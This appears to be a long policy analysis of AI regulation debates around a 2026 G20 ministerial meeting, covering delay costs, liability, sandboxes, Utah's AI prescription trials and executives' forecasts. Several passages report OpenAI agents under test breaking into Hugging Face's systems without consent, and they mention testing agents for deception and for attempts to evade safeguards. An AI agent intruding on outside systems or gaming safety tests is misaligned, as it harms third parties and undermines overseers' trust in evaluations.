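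Such a law is horizontal, meaning it covers a technology across all fields. A government can adopt a horizontal law, a new regulator or approval before release without the other two, though people often argue about them as if they were one proposal. For example, it could pass a horizontal law that requires developers to report serious incidents and let an existing consumer agency enforce it.

Supporters of horizontal rules point first to gaps between sectors. The British white paper acknowledged this problem and proposed central government functions to watch for risks that individual regulators might miss. Existing agencies may also lack the skills to oversee AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* argued that the G20 agreement shifts the burden to agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems". Training and money could fix some of that without a new law, though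 governments would have to provide them.

A risk in the model itself is a more difficult problem. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that its abilities can spread quickly to other people. A regulator that waits for a hospital or a bank to adopt the model would act too late to address any of these problems. The paper proposes safety standards for developers, registration and reporting, and ways to make companies comply, possibly including licences.

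One model may serve hospitals, banks and airlines, so a flaw in it would affect all of them. The hospital regulator can tell hospitals to stop using the model but may lack the authority to make the developer fix it, and the other regulators would each have to find the flaw themselves. It makes more sense for a single body to deal with the developer.

Horizontal rules also have drawbacks. Legislators must define AI, or specify which models to cover, in terms that may soon be out of date. They may also impose the same paperwork on trivial uses as on dangerous ones. The sector approach looks better for most uses, as with the diagnostic tool, because the harm depends on the setting. The argument for a horizontal rule is stronger when a flaw is in the model itself and carries over into different uses, because sector regulators are poorly placed to address it. The Carolina Principles leave room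 for both approaches. A narrow law on frontier models could count as filling a gap, but a broad one that repeated what medical device law already requires would be hard to reconcile with the text.

### Did members agree to create no new AI regulators?

Several news reports gave the impression that G20 members had agreed to avoid creating new AI regulators. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development", in Rozen's words. Afterwards, Eastland wrote for Bloomberg that the Carolina Principles call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance, and TechRepublic put the claim in its headline.

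The published documents contain no such clause. The Carolina Principles mention regulators only once, where ministers aim to engage closely with them and give them flexibility. The Ministerial Statement mentions regulation but not regulators.

| Account | On new rules | On new regulators |
|---|---|---|
| White House official, before the meeting | A hands-off approach | Members should not set them up |
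| Kratsios's prepared remarks | "Reserve" new regulation for novel considerations | No request in the passages Reuters quoted |
| Carolina Principles | "Focus" new regulation on novel considerations that existing law cannot adequately address | No clause |
| Ministerial Statement | The same, without "adequately" | No clause |
| Bloomberg's report of the outcome | Sector-specific approaches | Members should avoid creating them |

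The change from "reserve" to "focus" is small, but it makes novel considerations a priority for new regulation rather than its only permitted purpose. Kratsios may have been paraphrasing, and without a draft it is impossible to say whether another government asked for the softer verb.

The clause on regulators may be missing because American negotiators proposed one and dropped it when others objected, or because they made the request only in conversation. Another possibility is that reporters, who had no copy of the text on the first day, combined what the official told them with a document that favours existing frameworks.

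Some evidence suggests that no clause was deleted late. The other ideas that Rozen quoted from Kratsios's prepared remarks, about research, commercial opportunities and learning from earlier technologies, all have counterparts in the published principles. The request about regulators came separately, from the unnamed official. Delegates had also probably settled the principles by the first day, which left little time to remove a clause between those remarks and the final version. A clause could still have been removed weeks earlier.

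The host's own summary, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026), was published on the day of the agreement. It lists research, commercialisation and trusted adoption, but does not mention a promise to create no new AI regulators. Such a promise from China, Russia and the EU would have been a major success for Washington, and the department would very likely have mentioned it. The claim that they made one is best treated as a description of what the United States wanted.

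The promise would also have been awkward for the United States. While its officials were in Chapel Hill, the administration was still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a government agency. Sacks opposed any new body and spoke of "a thicket of laws" that already apply.

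The clauses that ministers agreed on make some new regulators easier to defend than others. An agency that took over the approval of AI medical devices from a health regulator would go against the preference for domain expertise. An agency that tested frontier models before release could fill a gap, since no sector regulator has that job. New rules also do not always require a new regulator. In the drone case, the FAA wrote Part 108 itself.

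The official's phrase "regulatory organizations" was also ambiguous, because it could mean national or international agencies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, took it to mean new institutions in general. She thought the request was effective because it was about procedure, and a country without a body to write rules will not get many rules. Ministers allowed for "engagement in international discussions" and neither proposed a new international body nor ruled one out.

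Canada was the member that most visibly differed in emphasis beforehand. A government spokesperson told Rozen that its delegation would urge countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". Stan presented this as pushing in the opposite direction from Washington, which slightly overstates what the spokesperson said. Canada did not call for new regulators, and a country can pursue safety through its existing ones.

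The final wording reflects Canada's position on public trust better than its position on safety. Ministers say in the introduction to the Carolina Principles that public trust helps people adopt technology. The word "safety" appears only in the Ministerial Statement, in a passage on using AI to compare test data between trading partners.

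## When governments should regulate a new technology

A government that finds a gap in its existing rules still has to decide when to fill it. It can act before a product goes on sale, while a few people try it under supervision, or after someone has come to harm. Ministers in Chapel Hill wanted governments to count what people lose by waiting for a new technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised them to regulate harm that has occurred, and Elon Musk wanted new things to be legal by default. All three ideas favour early adoption, but they rest on different premises, so a government could accept one and reject the others.

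### The cost of waiting

In the clause on delay, the G20 ministers aim to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they evaluate regulation. Opportunity cost here means the benefits people lose when they get a technology later or never. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People benefit from a useful technology only once they can use it.
2. A rule that holds the technology back costs them those benefits for as long as the delay lasts.
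3. Regulators notice the harm from a product they approved more readily than the benefits of one they held up.
4. Governments should therefore make a point of weighing the lost benefits against the harm that a delay would prevent.

Ministers did not state the point about regulators, but the clause would hardly be necessary without it. A patient injured by a faulty device may hire a lawyer, but a patient will probably never know that a better device would have caught their illness a year earlier.

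The comparison fits into a short formula. Delay pays if

**p × L × s > b × t**

where *p* is the probability that the technology causes a serious harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *s* is the share of that loss that the delay would prevent, *b* is the yearly benefit of the technology and *t* is the length of the delay in years. The left side is the loss a government can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is what people give up in the meantime.

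One hypothetical AI tool reads X-rays, and another helps to run an electricity grid. Each would bring benefits of $200 million a year, and the regulator is considering a year of extra testing for both.

| | X-ray tool | Grid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | 5% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Share that testing would prevent | 50% | 40% |
| Expected loss avoided | $25 million | $400 million |
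| Benefits lost in a year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result | Release now | Wait |

The grid tool is less likely to fail, but a failure would be so expensive that waiting is worth twice what it costs.

The value of *s* depends on what people do during the delay. If nobody tests or repairs anything, *s* is zero and waiting achieves nothing, however large the risk. *s* also does not grow steadily with time. Suppose the first three months of testing would prevent 30 per cent of the loss from the grid tool, and the next nine months only another 10 per cent. The first three months would avoid $300 million of expected loss and forgo $50 million of benefits, while the next nine would avoid $100 million and forgo $150 million. The regulator should therefore end the delay after three months, even though a full year also passes the test.

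Irreversible harm can make a delay worthwhile. When a government can withdraw a faulty product, the loss ends soon after someone notices the fault. If the X-ray tool did damage worth $1 billion a year and the regulator withdrew it after six months, the loss would be $500 million, and a year's delay would avoid only $12.5 million of expected loss. If nobody could stop the damage and it went on for 30 years, the loss would be $30 billion, and the same delay would avoid $750 million of expected loss, making it well worthwhile. Some AI releases are hard to reverse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked the ministers not to restrict such models, according to The Business Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

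The formula also leaves out the value of being able to choose later. A government that waits can still change its mind, an option it would lose by allowing an irreversible harm.

Supporters of early adoption can reply that delay also does irreversible harm, because some people die waiting for things that would have helped them. But benefits can be as uncertain as harms, and estimates of them often come from people selling the technology. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, an American company that sells an AI program for renewing prescriptions, puts the number of preventable deaths from missed medication at 125,000 a year in the United States. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. One program could remove only some of that difficulty. In Utah, where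 patients already use Doctronic's program, officials did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits" about three months into the trial, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

With new technologies, *p* is often a guess. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind admits as much about AI. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wrote in July that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree. A regulator in this position can turn the formula round and work out how likely the harm must be for delay to pay:

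**p > (b × t) ÷ (L × s)**

For the grid tool, waiting is the better choice if the risk is above 1 per cent. If the experts' estimates run from 2 to 10 per cent, they disagree about the risk but should all favour waiting. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the formula does not settle whether to wait, and a short delay to narrow the range may be best.

One objection to waiting is that a government could block almost any technology by imagining a catastrophe so large that even a tiny chance of it would justify waiting forever. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of how the harm would happen and how a delay would help prevent it. Claims about benefits, including some very large ones that ministers heard in Chapel Hill, should meet the same standard, because a large enough promise can justify almost any risk.

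The clause does not determine which way governments should decide. Ministers call for "trustworthy, secure, and timely approaches to adoption", so a government that delays a product to make it secure can claim to be following the text. The words "among other factors" also allow governments to consider whether the people harmed are the same people who benefit, which the formula leaves out.

### Actual and hypothetical harm

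After his conversation with Howard Lutnick, Huang told reporters that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", Eastland reported. His reasons were that AI is still in its formative stages and that each company must take it upon itself to develop the technology safely. He also thought fearful talk could lead a country to miss out on AI, which he called "the single worst outcome", according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders*.

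The argument that governments should wait for evidence of damage before they regulate a new technology has three premises: people are bad at predicting what a young technology will do, rules impose burdens even if the harms they target never occur, and companies will look after safety in the meantime.

Legislators can regulate a harm more precisely once people have seen it. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, a thief copies the voice of someone's grandson and calls the grandparent to ask for money. Police and banks have real cases to study, so legislators can target the step that matters, perhaps the bank transfer, without restricting the same software when it gives a voice to someone who can no longer speak. A law written ten years earlier might have banned both uses.

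Foreseeable harms are harder to classify as practical or hypothetical. Suppose an AI program renews prescriptions, and two of the drugs are dangerous together. Pharmacists have known about such combinations for decades, so the harm is hypothetical only in the sense that this program has not yet caused it. It would be odd to wait until a patient is poisoned before requiring a check. Huang might well agree, since he did not define his terms and could count a well-understood danger as "practical", but his advice would then allow a good deal of regulation in advance.

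In the summer of 2026, after the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, comparable incidents were reported at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Boursorama's *Lors d'une réunion du G20, Musk défend les centres de données* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who had asked in Chapel Hill for joint preparation, took a firmer line at a summit in Dublin in October, saying that the incidents undermine trust in AI and that the European Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the EU's AI Act. At the same summit, Hassabis called the incidents "early warning shots", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He thought they had been fairly minor because the systems are not yet very powerful, but that later ones could be major.

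If Hassabis is right, the distinction between actual and hypothetical harm does not help much here, because the actual harm was limited and the reason to act is to prevent a larger incident that has not happened. A government can treat the small incident as evidence about the larger one, as an airline does when it investigates a near miss.

Some catastrophes are too severe for governments to wait for evidence of actual harm before regulating. If an AI model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the first actual harm might be an epidemic. Huang's defenders can answer that governments cannot legislate against every frightening scenario, and that a rule based on a bad guess may prevent nothing.

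They have a point, but governments can get evidence without waiting for the damage. Hassabis proposes testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and testing agents for deception and attempts to get round their safeguards. If a test shows that a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory step, that is evidence, even if nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone. Engineers similarly calculate what load a bridge can carry instead of waiting for it to collapse.

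Huang offered cars and aircraft as examples of technology that became safer as it improved, according to ETV Bharat's *Tech Executives Sing Praises Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both did become safer, but not through engineering alone. Aviation regulators approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, and public investigators find out why aircraft crash so that other manufacturers can learn from it. Company responsibility also has limits, because firms have strong reasons not to hurt their own customers but weaker reasons to spend money protecting strangers, unless the strangers can sue.

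### Karp's case for liability

Alex Karp, who runs the American software company Palantir, would rely mainly on lawsuits and prosecutions. In July he said that Europe had "regulated itself out of business" (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*). He was more careful in Chapel Hill, where he told the meeting that he was not against regulation, but that rules can hurt the countries that adopt them for protection and that their long-term effects are hard to foresee. He wanted people who understand the technology very well to write the rules, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24.

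Later in September, Karp called for "reasonable guidelines that are enforced", with civil and criminal penalties for companies and executives whose systems cause harm. He would put these penalties in place before creating any new agency, according to NDTV Profit's *Palantir CEO Joins AI Safety Debate*.

The proposal fills a gap in Huang's argument. The law would punish only actual harm, but the threat of prison would give executives a reason to prevent hypothetical harm too. The job of predicting what might go wrong would fall to the company, which knows its product best, rather than to the government.

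Karp's approach suits the cloned voice and the bad prescription better than the virus, because liability works less well as the harm gets larger. Compensation does little for people who have been killed. A company worth $100 billion also cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such damage. Criminal penalties could partly make up for this if prosecutors can show who was at fault.

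### Permission by default

Musk told an audience that included Virkkunen and ministers from France, Germany and Italy that "new things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", according to Vanguard's *Musk defends AI data centers, slams EU rules at G20* (2026). He complained that things in the EU are generally illegal by default, which slows new technology considerably without stopping it. EU officials reject that description.

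Such a default rests on the idea that nobody knows in advance which inventions will succeed, so many people must be free to try. If they all need permission first, many will wait or give up, especially small companies without lawyers. The argument also assumes, though Musk did not spell this out, that governments can step in later if something goes wrong. If these premises hold, it makes sense to allow new things and forbid the bad ones as they appear.

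The phrase "default illegal" exaggerates how strict European AI law is. A company can sell a spam filter or a translation app in the EU without asking permission, and the AI Act concentrates on a limited set of uses and models. Musk has a better case on uncertainty, because a small firm may have to pay for legal advice just to find out whether it belongs in one of the stricter categories.

The United States also makes some new things illegal by default. A company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective, and a new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval. Musk's own company SpaceX needs an FAA licence to launch its rockets.

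In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress passed the first American law requiring companies to prove that a new medicine was safe before selling it. The law responded to actual harm, as Huang would want, but legislators drew a general lesson about medicines from one bad product. The requirement has since applied to every new medicine, including thousands that never hurt anyone.

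Governments can reasonably require approval before a product goes on sale when users cannot judge the danger themselves, mistakes are hard to undo, and a test can find the problem beforehand. AI products vary widely on all three conditions.

| | New medicine | New airliner | Ordinary AI app | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users judge the danger? | No | No | Often | Rarely |
| Can the maker undo a mistake? | Seldom | By grounding the fleet | Usually, with an update | Sometimes, but not once copies are public |
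| Are there reliable tests? | Yes, though rare side effects escape them | Yes, though not for every fault | For many uses | For some dangers |

Permission by default looks right for ordinary apps. Frontier models resemble the medicine in the first two rows, but the tests for them are less mature than those for medicines, so a regulator who demanded proof that one is safe might be asking for something nobody knows how to provide.

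David Sacks rejected an "FDA for AI", but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an agency similar to the FAA that could block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Approval does not guarantee safety. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Musk's own position had exceptions. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models so that safety work could catch up. Musk replied, "Dario is right", according to Financial Express' *Palantir CEO joins Altman, Musk in demanding AI guardrails*. His reply is compatible with his earlier position, because a company can slow down without a law requiring it to. But he had conceded that, for at least some AI models, the benefits of going more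 slowly may outweigh the drawbacks. Huang and Zuckerberg opposed slowing down.

### Hassabis's proposal for frontier models

Hassabis proposes letting most developers release models without prior approval and reviewing only the strongest models. A new American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and with independent experts on its board, would use test scores to decide which models count as frontier models. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessments work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Models from start-ups and universities below the frontier threshold would be exempt.

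A 30-day review delays a technology's benefits only briefly, so even a small chance of serious harm can justify it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, so that waiting a month would cost about $820 million. If the worst harm would cost $500 billion and the review would prevent a fifth of it, the wait would be worthwhile if the probability of that harm were above roughly 0.8 per cent. The most important assumption is that the review would prevent a fifth of the harm, because a review prevents none if it finds nothing or if the developer does not fix the problem it finds.

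One weakness of the plan is that a developer could try to keep a dangerous model just below the threshold, or train it to do well on tests that the industry helped to write. Hassabis expects the second problem and wants the body to develop its own secret tests eventually. Industry funding is another concern, though few governments could pay for such testing out of their existing budgets. Hassabis told the Dublin summit that researchers do not agree on what the risks are or how big, and he wants a framework that can adapt faster than regulation would.

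### Sandboxes and supervised trials

The regulatory sandboxes in the second part of the Carolina Principles are a way to learn about a product without banning it or releasing it to everyone. Ministers would use the results to revise old rules or write new ones. They justify faster approval for pilot projects by saying that supervised environments "carry lower risk".

A trial like this affects almost every term in the formula. Some people get the benefits straight away, the potential loss is smaller because fewer people use the product, and the regulator gets evidence about the probability of harm.

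Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, set up the first sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have followed. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe four steps:

1. **Application.** A company proposes a new product and a plan for testing it, with safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them.
2. **Selection.** The FCA chooses firms that offer consumers something new and useful and that need its help.
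3. **Testing.** The firm receives a restricted authorisation and sells to a limited number of customers for about six months. A case officer helps to design the test and explains the rules, while the firm sends in regular reports.
4. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report. It often applies for full authorisation, but may find that it needs none or that it has to change its business.

The researchers studied whether the sandbox helped young companies raise money. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Because the FCA picks promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway, the researchers compared firms that had entered with firms that the FCA admitted later. They also matched sandbox firms with outside firms by age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive.

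Both methods gave nearly the same results. In the two years after entering a sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, or around $700,000. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. In the published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

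The effect was strongest in the first six months and for small, young firms that investors know little about, so investors probably treated admission as an endorsement. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. This finding lends some support to Musk's complaint about uncertainty, but it also suggests that clear advice can help a company even if the rules stay the same.

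The study does not show that sandboxes are safe. In 2020 the researchers judged it too early to measure their effects on consumers or financial stability. A sandbox's stamp of approval could also cause problems if investors or customers trust a product before the trial has properly tested it.

The FCA has since extended the idea to AI with a programme called AI Live Testing. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. According to Retail Banker International (2026), the second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS, started in April 2026 and is testing AI with real customers for investment guidance, payments and anti-money-laundering checks. The FCA (2026) will publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no measured results yet.

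### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah has gone further with medicine. Its AI office can agree not to enforce certain state rules against a company for one to three years. In January 2026 it agreed to let Doctronic's program renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The program may not start a patient on a new drug or renew prescriptions for addictive ones. The contract keeps cybersecurity law fully in force and requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with AI (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

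During the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, doctors check only a sample. In the first five months the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, and the doctors thought nearly a third of these referrals were too cautious. Fierce Healthcare also reports that 97 per cent of renewals were judged appropriate by at least one of two doctors, a generous measure because it includes cases where the other doctor had doubts. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

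After about three months, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside test found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards, and in April it called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused, but later set up a joint working group with the board. The episode is awkward for the Carolina Principles because ministers want to use the expertise of existing regulators, and here a sandbox office waived medical rules before the doctors on the board knew. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford also criticised the contract for not making clear who is accountable if a mistake injures a patient.

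A state can suspend only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position.

Utah seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Nolla Health, whose program prescribes acne creams and gels, met with the licensing board before its trial began in October, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of the trial.

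| Patients | When a doctor checks the prescription |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Afterwards, in a weekly review |
| All later patients | Afterwards, in a monthly check of at least 10 per cent |

This is a sensible way to withdraw supervision, but 500 patients are enough to reveal only fairly common problems. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61 per cent chance (0.999^500) of seeing no cases among the first 500. That matters little for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness and dry skin. For a heart drug, the state would need many more patients or a longer period of full supervision.

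Limiting the number of customers protects people even less when the technology is a frontier model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. In Dublin, Hassabis suggested bringing in containment experts from biology and the nuclear industry. A supervised trial of a frontier model would have to control which outside systems the model can reach, as well as how many people use it.

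## What Elon Musk and Sam Altman said about AI's effects

The loss from delaying AI depends on what AI will bring, and ministers in Chapel Hill heard some very large estimates of its effects. Elon Musk gave his by video on 1 September, in a short conversation with Michael Kratsios. Sam Altman talked with Howard Lutnick over lunch the next day.

Both men run companies that sell what they were describing. Musk's company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, and SpaceX rents computing power to other AI developers, partly because it has its own electricity supply, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tells G20 Leaders AI Could Add $30 Trillion Yearly*. Tesla was also in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment, according to press reports cited by Fortune. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman described OpenAI's business as "selling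 tokens" (the small pieces of text that AI models process). He expects people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like water. Infobae reported that he told the ministers he was biased and was defending his business.

Musk hedged several of his forecasts, as the quotations in IANS (2026) and International Business Times show.

| Musk's forecast | How he put it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 20 to 30% to the world economy, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year | "probably", "my rough estimate" | No date |
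| AI can do anything digital | "probably" | End of 2027 |
| No human can compete with AI at writing software | "my prediction" | During 2027 |
| Well over a billion humanoid robots | "I would say" | About 2036 |
| At least 15 gigawatts too little power for AI chips | Credited to analysts | 2027 |

### A world economy 20 to 30 per cent larger

Musk was evidently rounding, because his percentages and dollar figures match only if the world produces $100 trillion a year, as it did in about 2022. World output is now around $120 trillion, so a gain of 20 to 30 per cent would be worth $24 trillion to $36 trillion.

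The words "per year" caused a bigger confusion in Gândul's *Previziunile lui Elon Musk la reuniunea G20*, a Romanian report that gave the estimate as economic growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year. That growth would make the world economy 6 to 14 times its present size within a decade. Musk's words fit a much smaller change, in which AI makes the economy 20 to 30 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, and it produces that extra output every year from then on.

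The extra annual growth needed depends on how long this takes, which Musk did not specify. For a total gain of *G* over *n* years, it is roughly (1 + *G*)^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time taken | Extra growth for a 20% gain | Extra growth for a 30% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 points a year | 5.4 points a year |
| 10 years | 1.8 points a year | 2.7 points a year |
| 20 years | 0.9 points a year | 1.3 points a year |

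The IMF expects less. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October 2025 that AI could raise global productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year, according to WAM's *IMF expects AI to be one of potential accelerators of global productivity* (2025). At the top of that range, AI would make the world economy about 8 per cent larger after ten years, and a 20 per cent gain would take 23 years. Studies from 2023 suggested a total gain of 7 per cent from generative AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI as a Driving Force for Industry and Economy* (2023).

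These estimates may be too low, because AI models have improved a great deal since economists made them. But the IMF's newer forecasts don't show a sudden jump in growth either. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. These forecasts are only weak evidence against Musk, because war in the Middle East is holding growth down and the forecasters assumed that the AI boom would moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

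Much of AI's measured economic effect so far comes from building it. AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to American growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*. Building a data centre adds to output even if the centre is never put to good use. American productivity has also been growing faster, which the IMF thinks "may in part" reflect AI.

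Musk expected the gain to come mainly from digital work. Suppose digital work accounts for a third of the cost of everything the world produces (an invented share). To produce 20 per cent more with the same people and equipment, the world would have to make today's output with a sixth less. If that saving came entirely from digital work, AI would have to halve the cost of such work. For a gain of 30 per cent, it would have to cut that cost by about 70 per cent. Cuts that large are conceivable if AI really can do anything digital.

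The calculation also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over will produce something else of similar value. If they stay unemployed, the world makes the same output with fewer workers and the gain does not appear. Georgieva estimated in October 2026 that AI would improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40 per cent of jobs. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported few signs of mass job losses in September, but also few signs of the wholesale reorganisation that big gains require. Economists cited by International Business Times described a similar wait with electricity, which brought the largest gains once businesses had rearranged their factories around it.

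The gains may also be very uneven. 32 countries account for 95 per cent of the world's growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April figures, partly because some countries supply or build AI and others do not. Even if Musk's estimate is right, it is unclear how much of the money would reach people in countries outside that group.

### Software and everything else digital

Musk predicted that AI would become "Stockfish-level good" at writing software "at some point next year", referring to a chess program that easily beats the best human players. International Business Times instead gives his range as 12 to 18 months, which runs into early 2028, and neither deadline has passed.

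The forecast about software extends a trend already supported by a good deal of evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also rated Astra, the model it was about to release, as its first with "critical" ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman told ministers that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, could probably do in 17 minutes what he used to expect of a start-up in three months, when he ran a training programme for new companies. That is about 1,800 times as fast as one person working 40 hours a week. The claim can hardly be true of everything a start-up does, such as finding customers, but it may well be true of writing code.

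Chess is unusually easy for a computer because the rules never change and everyone can see who won. Some programming is similar, since code either passes a test or fails it, but someone still has to decide what the program is for. Lutnick asked Altman who would supply that context if people did not know what to ask of AI. Altman answered that it would not come from OpenAI, which provides only "the engine". AI could therefore write better code than any human while people still did part of the work of making software.

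"Anything digital" is a much broader claim, and the evidence from programming supports it less well. An accountant's spreadsheet is digital, but a client also pays for someone who knows the business and is legally responsible for the accounts. Even if AI can do every digital task by the end of 2027, companies may take years to hand those tasks over, so this forecast could come true well before the one about the world economy.

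### A billion robots

Manufacturers delivered 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and Chinese companies made 97 per cent of them, Gândul reported. If the second half is similar, the year's total will be about 38,000. To reach a billion robots by the end of 2036, manufacturers would have to multiply deliveries by about 2.6 every year, even if no robot wore out.

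They are growing faster than that now, but from a tiny base. In the tenth year they would have to make about 620 million robots, nearly seven times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Musk says this would happen because robots will build more robots, slowly at first and then very quickly. No factory works that way yet, so this part of the forecast is extrapolation.

Musk also estimated that each robot would produce five times as much as a human worker, and that a billion of them would therefore outproduce all humans combined. At that rate they would do the work of 5 billion people, and about 3.6 billion people have jobs. But a week has only 4.2 times as many hours as a 40-hour working week, so even a robot that never stopped, including to recharge, would have to work about a fifth faster than a person to reach Musk's estimate. In November 2025 Musk said that there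 were no useful humanoid robots yet and that he thought Tesla would make the first, according to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025).

### The power shortage

The 15-gigawatt shortage Musk described would be about as large as the combined demand of New York City and San Diego. New York uses about 10 gigawatts in summer, and San Diego used more than 5 during a heat wave in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). A shortage of that size is plausible, given that OpenAI alone announced plans in 2025 for data centres that would use up to 27 gigawatts, though companies do not always build what they announce.

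Musk said the shortage arose because production of AI chips was rising by 40 to 50 per cent a year, while available power outside China was rising by only 10 to 20 per cent. He presumably meant the power that AI companies can obtain, because total electricity supply grows much more slowly. World demand for electricity rose by about 4 per cent in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and by nearer 3 per cent outside China. If Musk meant all electricity, his figure was several times too high, and the correct one would strengthen his case.

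He did not give the starting point needed to get 15 gigawatts from the growth rates. If supply and demand for AI power outside China balance this year, and demand then grows by 45 per cent and supply by 15 per cent, next year's gap will be 30 per cent of this year's demand. That gap reaches 15 gigawatts only if AI chips outside China already use 50 gigawatts. More efficient chips would make the gap smaller.

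Tom Brown of Anthropic also told the meeting that AI companies were in "a huge shortage" of power and labour, ETV Bharat reported. Two-thirds of Americans oppose a data centre in their own area, according to a poll cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, and this opposition could make the shortage worse. Musk saw an opportunity for countries that can build power stations quickly to sell electricity to AI companies and tax the data centres. A power shortage would also delay the other changes he forecast, since chips can't do digital work without power.

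### AI as electricity

Altman told ministers that refusing to have AI in a country would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as refusing electricity more than a century ago. In ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026), he called using AI "non-negotiable" but accepted that countries would regulate it in many different ways. He did not mind whether they built data centres or rented them abroad. No G20 government was proposing to refuse AI, so ministers could agree with all of this without relaxing any rules.

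The comparison works well in some respects. Electricity became useful in almost every industry, and countries that adopted it late were poorer for it. Altman acknowledged that people took time to make it safe. They did so partly through regulation, including wiring codes, inspections and controls on power companies' prices. The comparison works less well for accidents, because faulty wiring can burn down a house but can't break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

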